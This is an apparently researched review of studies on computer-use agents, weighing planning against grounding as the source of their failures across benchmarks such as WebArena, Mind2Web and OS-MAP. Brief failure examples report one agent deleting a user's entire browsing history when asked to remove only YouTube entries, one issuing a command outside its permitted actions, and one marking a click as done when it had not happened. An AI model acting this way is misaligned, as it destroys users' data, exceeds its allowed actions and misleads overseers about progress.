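Most planners write numbered lists, but there's no particular reason a list should suit a language model best. Zambrano and colleagues compared four formats for fixed plans, all written in ordinary text rather than a formal planning language such as PDDL. The sequential plan is the usual numbered list. The checklist has no set order and describes conditions to satisfy, such as "The email input field is filled with a valid email address." Pseudocode uses loops, if-statements and function names like `search_for_red_coat`, and the narrative plan is a passage of prose.

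To find tasks that an agent couldn't do without a plan, the study ran a simple agent with no planner on 381 WebArena tasks, using five models and five attempts per model. The agent completed 14 tasks in all 25 attempts. It never completed 158 others, and these became the hard set. Three of the models (GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then served as planner and executor in all nine combinations, with five attempts at each task for each format.

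The study treats the success rate as the product of two measures. The achievement rate is the share of tasks that a pair solved at least once in five attempts, and solved-task consistency is the share of attempts at those tasks that succeeded. GPT-4.1-mini planning in sequential format for Gemini had the highest achievement rate. That pair solved 17 of the hard tasks (10.7%) at least once, with a consistency of 47%, so its success rate was only about 5%.

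Zambrano and colleagues conclude that mixed pairs generally do better than one model in both roles, and this holds for achievement rate. The table gives averages over the four formats, with achievement rate first and success rate second.

| Planner | GPT-4.1-mini as executor | Qwen as executor | Gemini as executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4.8% / 2.2% | 5.7% / 2.1% | 9.0% / 4.2% |
| Qwen | 5.4% / 2.3% | 3.7% / 2.7% | 7.3% / 4.1% |
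| Gemini | 5.1% / 2.4% | 4.3% / 1.7% | 7.3% / 4.1% |

Mixed pairs solved slightly more tasks than single models, but less reliably. Their average achievement rate is 6.1%, compared with 5.2% for single models, a difference of one or two tasks out of 158, while their success rate is 2.8%, compared with 3.0%. The choice of executor mattered more than the choice of planner. Averaged over planners, the achievement rate ranges from 4.5% with Qwen as executor to 7.9% with Gemini, whereas the averages for the three planners are all between 5.4% and 6.5%. This doesn't show that grounding was the obstacle, because the executor here makes the middle decision as well as the click.

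No plan format was best in every case. Narrative plans had the highest average success rate, 3.5%, compared with 2.8% for checklists, 2.7% for sequential plans and 2.5% for pseudocode. Narrative plans did particularly well with GPT-4.1-mini as executor, while Qwen tended to do better with checklists. Each combination had so few successes that these patterns could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

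Zambrano and colleagues also credit planning with every success on the hard set, because the agent without a planner had failed all of those tasks. This seems to overstate the effect of planning. The set shrank from 188 tasks after one attempt per model to 158 after five, and it was still shrinking, so more attempts without a planner would probably have solved some of the remaining tasks. Together, the planning set-ups solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once, but they had up to 195 attempts at each task, compared with 25 for the agent without a planner.

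The study included an agent that rewrote its plan at every step, using one model to produce both the plan and the action in the same reply. Static plans were generally more consistent. In one task, the agent had to cut a product's price by 10%. It calculated the new price correctly, but then kept reducing it until it ran out of steps. In another, it marked clicking "Go" on a map as done when it hadn't clicked it, then waited for directions that never appeared. These failures are only weak evidence against revising plans, because this agent also lacked a separate planner. Erdogan and colleagues' agent also revised its plan at every step, but did so in a separate call.

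### Whether agents follow their plans

An executor that gets its plan as text can drift away from it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often this happens and then tried to prevent it. In their study, planning means choosing one of four modes and writing a plan to match:

- **Predefined:** the agent writes a full plan and follows it without changes.
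- **Sequential:** the agent carries out one step, looks at the result and revises the rest if necessary.
- **Hierarchical:** one part of the agent divides the task into subgoals and hands them to workers.
- **Search:** the agent writes up to four rival plans, tries each from a fresh start, and a judge model picks the best attempt.

The plan first went to a generic executor that reasons and acts one step at a time, a common design known as ReAct. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Across three models, the agents kept to the plan in 12% to 45% of attempts on household tasks, recorded website tasks and programming tasks. On WebArena, they did so in 42% to 68% of attempts. Agents kept to longer plans less often. In the household tasks, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of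 those with six or seven.

These percentages are rough. Two people who checked 100 attempts agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their agreement with the program was about the same. Departing from the plan also isn't always a mistake, since the plan may include an unnecessary step.

Oota and colleagues then built a separate executor for each mode, so that the program running the agent enforced the structure. With a hierarchical plan, for instance, the program hands out the subgoals in order and doesn't rely on the model to remember them. The underlying models had no extra training. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4:

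| Tasks | No plan | Plan as text | Predefined | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search | Model picks the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% | 72.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% | 41.5% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% | 46.0% |
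| Mind2Web (recorded website tasks) | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.7% | 5.1% |

Oota and colleagues' headline results compare a plan given as text with the mode that turned out best for the tasks. By that comparison, the success rate nearly doubled on ALFWorld, to 91.8%, and went up by about eight percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. An agent in use would have to choose its mode beforehand, and when DeepSeek-V4 did so, it completed 72.1% of the ALFWorld tasks and 41.5% of the software repairs. Its choices suited individual tasks no better than a random draw with the same overall mix of modes. On WebArena, predefined and sequential plans with their own executors did worse than the same model with a plan given as text, so enforcing a plan's structure helps only if the structure is good.

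Search also gets more attempts than the other modes, between three and four per task on average. To measure the effect of extra attempts, Oota and colleagues ran the agent without a plan three times and had the same kind of judge pick the best attempt. The agent scored 52.6% on ALFWorld this way, far below Search's 91.8%, and at least one of the three attempts succeeded on only 60.0% of tasks. On WebArena, at least one attempt succeeded on 59.4% of tasks, slightly above Search's score, but the judge often picked a failed attempt, so the actual score was 45.2%. Search also needs to reset the environment between attempts, which is possible in a simulator but not after an agent has sent a real email. The hierarchical results may therefore be more useful for computer use.

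How good a plan looked was only weakly related to whether it worked. A judge model rated the ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3 without seeing what happened next. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 when the generic executor got them as text and 2.53 in Search mode, yet the success rate was almost twice as high in Search mode. Within each mode, the correlation between a plan's rating and success on the task was never above 0.19.

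### Stored skills and retrieved instructions

Many computer tasks are made of known routines, such as opening a settings page or formatting a document, so an agent doesn't have to work out everything from scratch. In *CUA-Skill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a library of 478 of these routines, called skills, for Windows programs. Each skill has a description, arguments to fill in and a small graph of the actions that carry it out, with branches for variations such as an unexpected dialog box. A skill takes 3.75 basic actions on average and at most 20.

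At each step, the planner looks at the screen and writes several search queries for skills that might help. It then picks a skill from the short list that the system retrieves, or falls back on a basic action such as a click. If it picks a skill, the planner fills in the arguments, the program follows the stored graph, and a grounder finds any element that the graph requires. The agent then records whether the skill worked. The planner thus chooses the subgoal, and the stored graph determines most of the intermediate steps that an executor would otherwise have to choose.

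Chen and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tested this on WindowsAgentArena, a set of desktop tasks. The skills helped every planner they tried:

| Planner | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 6.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.6% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5 | 34.6% | 50.3% |

The strongest planner gained the most percentage points, so a skill library doesn't make up for a weak planner. At its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 scored only 33.3% even with the skills. Choosing a skill and filling in its arguments evidently still takes substantial reasoning.

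Having reliable skills in the library wasn't enough for the agent to complete most Excel tasks. The Excel skills worked every time in tests where the system already had the right skills and arguments. In the full benchmark, where the planner had to choose them, the agent completed only 6 of 24 Excel tasks. The two sets of tasks are different, however, and some of the benchmark's tasks may need skills that the library lacks.

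Retrieved instructions are a looser form of help because they give the agent text to follow rather than a routine to run. In *PGGA*, Hsiung, Chen and colleagues test Amazon's Plan-Grounded GUI Agent on 57 tasks in an iPhone's settings, such as changing the language to Spanish. A planner writes a search query from the task and the opening screenshot. GPT-5.4 then searches the web and turns the results into a numbered plan. For comparison, the researchers also made "expert" plans by having a language model rewrite the correct sequence of actions as instructions. An expert plan specifies each action as well as the subgoals, so the executor only has to keep its place in the plan and find each element on the screen.

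| Executor | Goal only | Retrieved plan | Expert plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShowUI-2B | 1.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| GTA1-7B | 0.0% | 29.8% | 45.6% |
| PGGA-2B | 7.0% | 19.3% | 54.4% |

GTA1-7B, the grounder from the previous section, had no extra training for these tasks. PGGA-2B is ShowUI-2B fine-tuned to follow plans. Without that fine-tuning, even a correct plan barely helped ShowUI-2B.

GTA1 correctly located 40.7% of elements when given only the goal and 83.0% when given expert plans. The plans can't have changed its ability to find a described button, so much of its apparently poor grounding was a failure to work out which button to press. The remaining errors add up over a task. With expert plans, GTA1 got 82.6% of steps right, and the average task has 4.23 steps. If errors were independent, it would complete about 44% of tasks (0.826^4.23), close to the actual 45.6%.

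The same calculation for retrieved plans predicts 16%, well below the actual 29.8%. Errors must therefore have clustered in certain tasks, as would happen if some retrieved plans were entirely right and others were badly wrong. Of the two better executors, PGGA-2B completed five more tasks than GTA1 with expert plans but six fewer with retrieved ones. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that PGGA-2B follows instructions too literally, so a missing or misplaced step can ruin the attempt, and that GTA1 is better at ignoring or repairing a faulty step.

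## Tests that locate the failure in planning or in execution

Hsiung and colleagues ran a kind of oracle test when they gave their iPhone agents expert plans. In an oracle test, researchers replace one part of an agent with correct answers and measure the change in success rate. A large increase means that part was holding the agent back, while little change means other parts cause most of the failures.

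Suppose an agent plans a step correctly with probability $p$ and, when it has planned correctly, grounds the step correctly with probability $q$. It then gets the whole step right with probability $pq$. Perfect grounding would raise this to $p$, and perfect planning would raise it to $q$, so the gains are

$$\text{perfect grounding: } p-pq \qquad\qquad \text{perfect planning: } q-pq$$

Planning has more room for improvement when $p$ is smaller than $q$. But both numbers depend on which decisions count as planning, and three groups that ran such tests on web agents reached different conclusions.

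### A person does the clicking

Zheng and colleagues tested SeeAct, a web agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4V. They count the model's description of the next action, such as "click the 'Find Your Truck' button", as planning. Normally the model must then find that button in a list of candidate elements. In the oracle version, a person reads the description and does what the model evidently meant.

The tasks came from Mind2Web, a dataset of 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. People demonstrated each task while software saved the pages and recorded which elements they used. To test an agent, researchers show it the saved pages one step at a time and check whether its action matches the demonstration. These are the shares of steps that SeeAct got right, on 30 tasks of each type:

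| Who finds the element | New tasks | New websites | New kinds of website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, from a list | 39.1% | 32.7% | 42.0% |
| A person | 61.9% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

The bottom row gives $p$, and dividing the top row by it gives $q$, which is between 50% and 68%. On the saved pages, then, locating an element was about as hard for GPT-4V as choosing the right action.

The model did even worse when it had to read numbered boxes drawn over the screenshot, getting 14% to 24% of steps right. Zheng and colleagues looked at 100 cases in which the model had described the right action but picked the wrong box. In 54 of them it made up a label for an element that had none, and in the rest it mixed up the labels of different boxes.

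Zheng and colleagues also ran 90 tasks on live websites, where a person judged whether the agent had completed each task, by any route. The success rate was 37.8% when the model did its own grounding and 51.1% when a person did it. The gap was wider on longer tasks, since a wrong click can make later steps fail. They concluded that GPT-4V could be a general-purpose web agent if someone solved grounding.

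The live results only partly support this. Even with a person doing the clicking, the agent failed 49% of the tasks, presumably mostly because it chose the wrong actions. With $p$ at 51% and $q$ at 74% (37.8 divided by 51.1), perfect planning would have helped more than perfect grounding.

### The instruction names the element

Shlomov and colleagues at IBM also used Mind2Web and also counted choosing the next action as planning, but they concluded that planning is the main bottleneck. In their grounding test, each instruction named the element, such as "Click Submit". A program listed the page's interactive elements and ranked them by how closely their text matched the instruction, and GPT-4o then picked one. It picked correctly in 703 of 777 steps, or 90.4%.

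They then took those 703 steps and gave the model only the overall goal and the earlier actions. Accuracy fell to 47.4%, or 49.1% with a better ranking of the elements. Since the planning test covers only steps that the agent had already grounded correctly, the product of the two rates is the share of all 777 steps on which it passed both tests:

$$0.904\times 0.474\approx 0.43$$

Perfect grounding would raise this to about 0.47, assuming the model plans equally well on the other 74 steps. Perfect planning would raise it to 0.90. On these figures, perfect planning would add about ten times as much as perfect grounding.

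Shlomov and colleagues also tried shorter lists of elements, always including the recorded one:

| Elements to choose from | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 86% | 75% | 70% | 64% | 62% | 58% | 47% |

They regard 86% as surprisingly low for a choice between two elements, and take it as further evidence that the model can't plan. But the other element may sometimes have been just as good a choice. The drop from 86% to 47% is also hard to explain by planning alone. The goal and the page stayed the same, so a model that had already decided what to click should have found it in a long list nearly as often as in a short one. Either the model hadn't firmly decided beforehand and chose by comparing the options, or the longer lists made the right element harder to pick out.

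### How much depends on the design of the test

Zheng and colleagues distinguish planning from grounding in the same way as Shlomov and colleagues, so their definitions can't explain the disagreement. The models may explain some of it, since GPT-4o is newer than GPT-4V. But the IBM test also made grounding easier in several ways.

The instructions in the IBM test used each element's own label, whereas SeeAct had to match GPT-4V's wording to the page. Before sampling, the IBM researchers dropped 823 steps, about 11% of those otherwise usable, because their program had failed to list the right element. They later removed 218 of the 995 sampled steps because the page had a second element with the same label, such as a button and a link both labelled "Jobs".

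If we count the unlisted elements as failures and assume that the agent guesses right half the time between identical elements, grounding accuracy would fall from 90% to about 72%, and the product would fall to 0.34. Perfect grounding would then add 13 percentage points and perfect planning 38, so planning would still look like the bigger problem. This estimate may slightly understate the grounder's accuracy. Shlomov and colleagues attribute at least half of its 74 errors to Mind2Web, where an instruction like "Click on 5" might refer to a number of bedrooms or a date.

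The planning score, by contrast, is too low, because the agent gets no credit for a valid sequence of steps that differs from the recording, such as filling in a flight's destination before the departure city.

With a person doing the grounding, SeeAct completed 51.1% of tasks on live websites but only 13.3% on saved pages, where every step had to match the recorded action. Tasks averaged about seven steps, so if errors were independent, these rates would correspond to getting 91% and 75% of steps right. More than half of the apparent errors on saved pages would then be harmless, either because the agent took another valid route or because it could recover on a live site.

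If the same proportion of the IBM model's errors were harmless, its planning accuracy would be about 81%, higher than the 72% estimate for grounding. These numbers are much too rough to show that grounding was the bottleneck, but they suggest that much of the tenfold difference comes from the test's design.

### People write the subgoals

Aghzal and colleagues draw the line between planning and execution at a higher level, counting the choice of each action as execution. They gave GPT-5 nano, a small model, human-corrected plans for 104 tasks on live websites. It completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded at 36.4% of the tasks. The plans averaged about three subgoals, so if errors were independent, the model completed roughly 73% of subgoals. With the same kind of plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded at 29.2% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 17.3%.

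Most tasks therefore failed even when the subgoals were right. Comparing human plans with the agent's own shows how much its planning contributed to the failures. GPT-5 nano's plans in ordinary English worked less well than the human plans, but its plans in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) worked almost as well. PDDL is a formal notation in which a step looks like `(filter_by_price "low")`, and a separate file states what must be true before each step and what becomes true after it.

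| | Human plan | Plan in English | Plan in PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgoals per plan | 3.04 | 5.51 | 4.39 |
| Actions per task | 7.08 | 11.94 | 8.89 |
| Human steps with one exact counterpart | – | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | – | 29.4% | 15.4% |

The model rarely left out a step when it planned in English. It more often split one step into several or added unnecessary steps, and the formal notation seems to have reduced both problems. However, the model that judged whether the agent had completed each subgoal also received the PDDL file, which may have affected its judgments.

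When a plan failed, the agent could revise it once, either from the last successful subgoal or from scratch. This raised both subgoal completion and task success substantially for GPT-5 nano, but very little for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The revised plans looked less like the human ones. For plans written in PDDL, the share of human steps missing rose from 2.2% to 14.5%. This may be partly because the prompt told the model to list only the remaining steps if it was continuing an old plan, although plans in English show no such rise. Aghzal and colleagues don't compare replanning with a second attempt at the original plan, so its benefit is hard to separate from the benefit of trying again.

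The format of the actions greatly affected how often the model produced invalid ones. When it had to write out both the action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, often because it named an element that didn't exist. The rate was only 2% when it chose a number from a list of valid actions. With the broader set of actions, it was 3%.

A valid action can still be useless. Aghzal and colleagues found that a model choosing by number often chose arbitrarily when it was unsure, and that a model with the broader set of actions tended to fall back on a web search or a guessed address. About a third of the guessed addresses didn't work. Overall, 34.2% of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page.

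These results come from small, cheap models that read each page as text, without screenshots, so they may be weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. GPT-5 nano also judged its own success, and people who checked 50 of its final verdicts agreed with 43. More seriously, Aghzal and colleagues ran no test with perfect execution, in which a person would carry out the model's own plans and count how many led to success. Without such a test, a weak executor can hide the value of a better plan. If the executor succeeds only 40% of the time with a correct plan, raising the share of correct plans from 80% to 100% increases overall success by just eight percentage points.

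### One weakness under two names

Suppose an agent chooses the right subgoal 90% of the time, the right next action 50% of the time and the right element 90% of the time, each given that the earlier decisions were right. If choosing the action counts as planning, as in the IBM study, planning succeeds 45% of the time and grounding 90%. If it counts as execution, as in Aghzal and colleagues' study, planning succeeds 90% of the time and execution 45%. The same agent would therefore have a planning bottleneck in one study and an execution bottleneck in the other.

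The numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern fits the evidence fairly well. The IBM agent usually found an element when the instruction named it, and GPT-5 nano's PDDL plans worked nearly as well as human plans. In both studies, most of the remaining errors could have come from choosing the next action.

In one of Aghzal and colleagues' examples of such an error, the agent has to find deals at Great Escape, a Six Flags theme park, and its current subgoal is to select the park on the company's website. It opens the menu and tries to select "Great Escape Park", but the selection fails. It repeats both steps twice more. The subgoal is sensible and the agent has found the menu, but it doesn't try anything else when the selection fails.

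In the IBM study, the researchers also tested subgoals by having a language model write a paragraph on how to approach each task and showing it to the agent at every step. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 49.1% for their best agent without the paragraph. The gain would probably have been larger if the main problem had been the lack of an overall plan. However, the paragraphs may not have been good plans, because the researchers instructed the model to avoid suggesting a search or scrolling.

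### The obstacle changes with the task

The bottleneck also depends on how much the user leaves to the agent. *OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 416 desktop tasks by how much the agent has to work out for itself. In the easiest group, the user specifies each operation and the agent only carries it out. In the second, the user gives a goal and everything behaves predictably. In the third, the agent must adapt to surprises, and in the fourth it must coordinate a long job, often across several applications. Choosing the next action counts as planning here, because the agent doesn't have to do it when the user specifies every operation.

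| Agent | Follow given operations (25 tasks) | Plan in a predictable setting (234) | Adapt to surprises (115) | Coordinate a long job (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 12.0% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o with GUI-Actor-7B as grounder | 40.0% | 15.1% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 48.0% | 14.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| People | 96.0% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 59.5% |

The two GPT-4o rows are the closest thing here to an oracle test, although GUI-Actor-7B is far from a perfect grounder. Adding it helped a great deal with given operations and predictable tasks. It made almost no difference to the harder tasks, where GPT-4o's other weaknesses were enough to make it fail. Whether grounding appears to be the main problem or a minor one therefore depends on how hard the tested tasks are.

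Comparing columns is less informative, because the harder tasks differ from the easy ones in more than the amount of help given. People also did worse on the harder tasks. The group with given operations has only 25 tasks, so each one accounts for four percentage points.

Chen and colleagues examined failed runs in each group and found different problems:

- **Given operations:** agents had trouble locating elements without text, such as a green block.
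- **Predictable tasks:** they usually had a reasonable plan but ignored a condition. One agent deleted the whole browsing history when the user had asked it to remove only the YouTube entries.
- **Surprises:** they struggled to find another way when something went wrong, such as when a full-screen window hid the controls they needed.
- **Long jobs:** they did things in the wrong order, for example filling in a form before reading the emails that contained the answers.

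About 15% of failures came from poor instruction following, such as using actions that weren't on the permitted list. For instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet issued a command to open the file explorer when it could use only basic mouse and keyboard actions. This kind of error isn't clearly a failure of planning or of grounding, because the agent had chosen what to do but hadn't yet tried to locate an element.

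All of these agents date from 2025 or earlier. Grounding has improved a lot since then, so the results for given operations are probably the most out of date.

### Error counts from 2026

Several groups published breakdowns of failed runs in 2026. These breakdowns are weaker evidence than an oracle test, because when a run contains both a bad plan and a missed click, fixing only one may not make it succeed. However, they cover newer agents and longer tasks.

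Results depend on the strength of the model. *DSAgentBench* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 275 data-science tasks that required code editors, terminals and browsers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 56.7% of the tasks, but every open model stayed below 1%. Rahman and colleagues report that the open models often failed at navigating the operating system, coordinating tools and reasoning over several steps. If an agent can't reliably operate the software, the test can't show how well it plans a data analysis.

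Failure labels can also mislead because studies define them differently. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), an AI model sorted 604 failed runs by agents built on four models, and a person settled the unclear cases. The paper attributes 90.2% of failures in its ordinary computer-use setting to a type of "context grounding" error, in which the agent failed to match the user's description to a suitable item on the website. The term doesn't mean that the agent couldn't find something on the screen. Zheng and colleagues would count it as a planning failure if an agent picked the wrong item and clicked it accurately.

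*Fara-1.5* (2026) avoids this confusion by using finer categories. It separates choosing the wrong product or person from clicking in the wrong place after identifying the right target, and it has another category for trying to use an element that isn't on the screen.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest share of failures involving planning errors. Human annotators reviewed 579 failed runs by Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen agents on web, phone and desktop tasks. They marked 86% of the runs as containing a reasoning or planning error. A run could have several labels, so other errors may also have contributed to some of these failures.

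Sun and colleagues also define planning errors very broadly, counting poor task breakdowns, ignorance of the software, stopping too early and repeating the same actions. They call a failure an "action error" only if the agent had the right plan and the right element but used the wrong coordinates, keys or command format. These definitions put most of the middle decision under planning, and probably the Great Escape agent's repeated menu selections too.

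Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, give a third category to errors of checking and feedback. They reviewed 150 older public runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7% of them the agent had done the task and the benchmark had wrongly rejected its work, and another 4.7% involved broken tasks. After also setting aside a few unclear cases, they sorted the 122 genuine failures by the earliest error that made the run fail:

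| Cause | Share of genuine failures |
|---|---|
| Checking and feedback | 39.3% |
| Planning | 35.2% |
| Execution and grounding | 13.9% |
| Other or unclear | 11.5% |

Grounding errors in the narrow sense, meaning the wrong coordinates or control, caused only 9 of the 122 failures. The most common error by far was repeating an action that had no effect, which accounted for 36. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results".

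Dong and colleagues count repetition as a planning error if the agent can't come up with another approach, and as a feedback error if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that nothing has changed. The two are often hard to tell apart. The two AI models that first labelled the runs agreed only moderately on the causes of failure (a kappa of 0.41), and people settled the disagreements.

Whether planning or execution accounts for more of the genuine failures depends on how those 36 failures are classified. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, they would probably be planning errors, which would put planning at 65% of the genuine failures and execution at 14%. Aghzal and colleagues would classify them as execution errors, which would put execution at 43% and planning at 35%.

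## Why a constrained action space should be easier to learn from examples

Knowing which part of an agent fails more often doesn't settle which part is easier to improve. A model may click badly only because it has seen few examples, and then a modest amount of training could fix the problem. There is a plausible argument that clicking should be easier to learn from examples than planning. It has five premises:

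- A click has a definite correct region, while a goal has many acceptable plans.
- A program can check a click automatically.
- Developers can generate examples of clicks in bulk.
- Skill at clicking transfers from one program to another.
- Finding an element takes a single prediction, while a planner's later inputs depend on its earlier choices.

In this argument, clicking means only grounding, and planning means writing subgoals. Choosing the next action fits neither category well. There are often several good next actions, and each one changes the screen the model sees next. The argument therefore gives much less reason to expect an executor that chooses its own actions to learn quickly.

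### One right place, many right plans

A button 40 pixels wide and 20 high covers 800 of the 2,073,600 pixels on a 1920-by-1080 screen, or 0.04%. A planner that must pick five subgoals, in order, from a menu of 20 can produce 20⁵ = 3.2 million sequences.

The two numbers of possible answers are surprisingly close for an argument about a constrained action space. A random click hits the button once in 2,592 tries. A random plan is right once in 3.2 million tries if the subgoals work in only one order. If they work in any order, 120 sequences are right, or about one in 26,700. Random planning is worse, but neither method would work.

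The bigger difference is that a program can score any of the two million clicks by comparing it with the button's edges, while no similar check exists for the 3.2 million plans. Someone has to carry out or judge each one. Real planners also write subgoals in free text, which makes the number of possible plans far larger.

Supervised fine-tuning has particular trouble with tasks that have many acceptable answers. Suppose all 120 orders work equally well and the people who recorded the training data each picked one at random. The best imitator gives each order a probability of 1/120. It matches the recorded plan on 0.8% of test tasks but succeeds at all of them. Its average training loss can't fall below −ln(1/120), or about 4.8 per plan, however much data it gets. Low agreement with recorded plans is therefore weak evidence that a planner has learned badly.

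Having many good plans to choose from can still cause problems if the planner starts over at every step, because it may pick a different order each time and end up repeating some subgoals and skipping others.

Grounding has a milder version of this problem when training accepts only the centre of a button, but rewarding any click inside the button's bounding box removes it. The premise fails outright in a few cases, such as a slider with no visible mark at the requested value or an instruction that names an icon not on the screen.

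### Checks and bulk examples

A program can check a click only if it is given the element that the description refers to. The code of web pages supplies this information, which let grounding researchers build datasets of millions of elements. The check doesn't show whether clicking that element was a good idea, so it is less useful for an executor that chooses its own actions.

Recorded attempts are a slower source of data, and they also give the executor more examples than the planner, with about eight actions for every plan.

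Plans can still be checked, though. A formal planning problem comes with a file of rules, usually written in PDDL. A validator such as VAL can use these rules to step through any plan, however unusual, and report whether an action breaks a rule or the plan fails to reach the goal.

Training data for formal problems can also be generated and checked automatically. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, generated random problems in ten domains, solved them with a conventional planning program and kept the solutions that the plan validator VAL accepted. This gave them 40,000 examples. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026), on supervised training for the same kind of planning, attributes its method's strength to labels that a verifier has already certified.

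A validator can also give more information than a pass or a fail. *Teaching LLMs to Plan* (Verma, La et al., 2025) found that detailed validator feedback worked better than pass-or-fail feedback in every domain and for every model tested. After training with detailed feedback, GPT-4 produced valid plans for 91%, 59% and 78% of problems in the three domains.

Websites don't come with such a rulebook. In *Computer Use: Modern Moravec's Paradox*, Yu Su (2025) describes a graphical interface as an incomplete picture of a hidden program whose rules the agent has to infer. Su is a computer scientist at Ohio State University who co-wrote the SeeAct and UGround papers. In online checkout, one of his examples, some shops ask for a login, an address and a delivery method before payment, while others take the payment first and create an account afterwards. Nobody has written a validator for either kind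 of shop, and one written for the first would reject good plans for the second.

It is still possible to run a plan and see whether the task succeeds, but that result depends on the executor as well.

Checking answers and producing examples in bulk both depend on whether a task has known rules. Most clicking tasks do, in the sense that the page's code gives the answer, but most planning for computer use doesn't. Researchers can test whether planning itself is hard to learn by training models on planning problems that do have known rules.

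### Planning with the open-endedness removed

Li, Chen and Varakantham (2024) ran an experiment of this kind in *Unlocking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models with Maximum Diversity Fine-tuning*. In their study, planning means writing out every action in advance, so it includes choosing the next action, and the model doesn't have to find anything on a screen.

The experiments used only two domains, both with small action spaces. In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges coloured blocks into a required set of stacks, one block at a time. In Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Blocksworld has four kinds of action (pick up, put down, stack and unstack), which makes 2n² possible actions with n blocks, or 50 with five. VAL counted a plan as correct if it reached the goal by any valid route.

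Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 3.6% of four-block problems and Llama-3-8B solved none, even with a worked example in the prompt. After fine-tuning on 1,000 four-block problems, they solved 91.9% and 91.3%. In Logistics, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples raised both models' success rates from less than 1% to about 73%, and 4,000 examples raised Llama-3-8B's to 94.7%.

Li, Chen and Varakantham also tested the fine-tuned models on problems from Valmeekam and colleagues, who had argued that language models plan badly. GPT-3.5-turbo solved 90.6% and Llama-3-8B 84.3%, apparently after training on 1,000 examples. People had solved 78%.

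A thousand examples is few compared with the 9,000 or so that UI-AGILE used to improve a model's clicking, or the millions that other grounding models have used. So planning doesn't seem especially hard to learn from examples, at least in these two domains.

Planning gets harder to learn quickly as the problems grow. When GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on 1,000 problems of one size and tested on the same size, it solved 91.9% of problems with four blocks, 84.8% with five and 70.6% with six. Llama-3-8B needed about 20,000 randomly chosen five-block problems to reach 99%, but only about 7,500 when Li, Chen and Varakantham chose them for variety by grouping problems with a similar structure and taking one from each group.

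The results are much worse when the test problems differ from the training problems, as two later studies also found. Belcamino and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on their ten domains and tested it on 500 problems from two new ones. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on the shortest or nearly shortest plans for three to five blocks and tested it on up to ten.

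| Model and training problems | Success on similar problems | Success on different problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 1,000 with four blocks | 91.9% | 34.0% with six blocks |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, 200 from Blocksworld | 72.4% | 0.3% in Logistics |
| Gemma-2-9B, three to five blocks | 100% | 59% with six blocks, 6% with ten |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ten domains | 82.9% | 0% in two new domains |

The Gemma figures are averages of three training runs, which varied a lot. With six blocks, the standard deviation was 27 percentage points.

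In the new domains, Belcamino and colleagues' model usually wrote its actions correctly and seldom broke a rule, but its plans looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal. Further training with VAL's output as a reward didn't raise its score above zero.

Emami and colleagues saw something similar in models trained on short random sequences of legal moves. On problems with six to ten blocks, between 51% and 72% of these models' plans contained no illegal move, but none of the plans reached the goal. Simple classifiers could distinguish legal from illegal actions using the models' internal activations, even on the larger problems. The models had evidently learned the rules of Blocksworld but not how to use them to reach a goal.

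Some of what the models learned also depended on the wording. Belcamino and colleagues trained another version of their model on plans without time stamps and brackets, which don't affect what a plan does. It scored 4% in Blocksworld, compared with 90% for the ordinary version. When they replaced the names of objects and actions with arbitrary symbols, the score in a domain called Maintenance fell from 98% to zero, although the Blocksworld score improved slightly.

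Grounders transfer much better than this, as UGround did from web pages to desktop software. Of the five premises, the one about transfer has the most striking supporting evidence.

However, the comparison is rather unfair to planning, because UGround was trained on hundreds of thousands of varied screenshots, while the planning models were trained on between one and ten artificial domains. Belcamino and colleagues acknowledge that ten domains may be too few for general planning skill to emerge, and that they tested only one small model. Mixing domains did little harm in Li, Chen and Varakantham's experiments, where models trained on Blocksworld and Logistics together did about as well in each domain as models trained on that domain alone.

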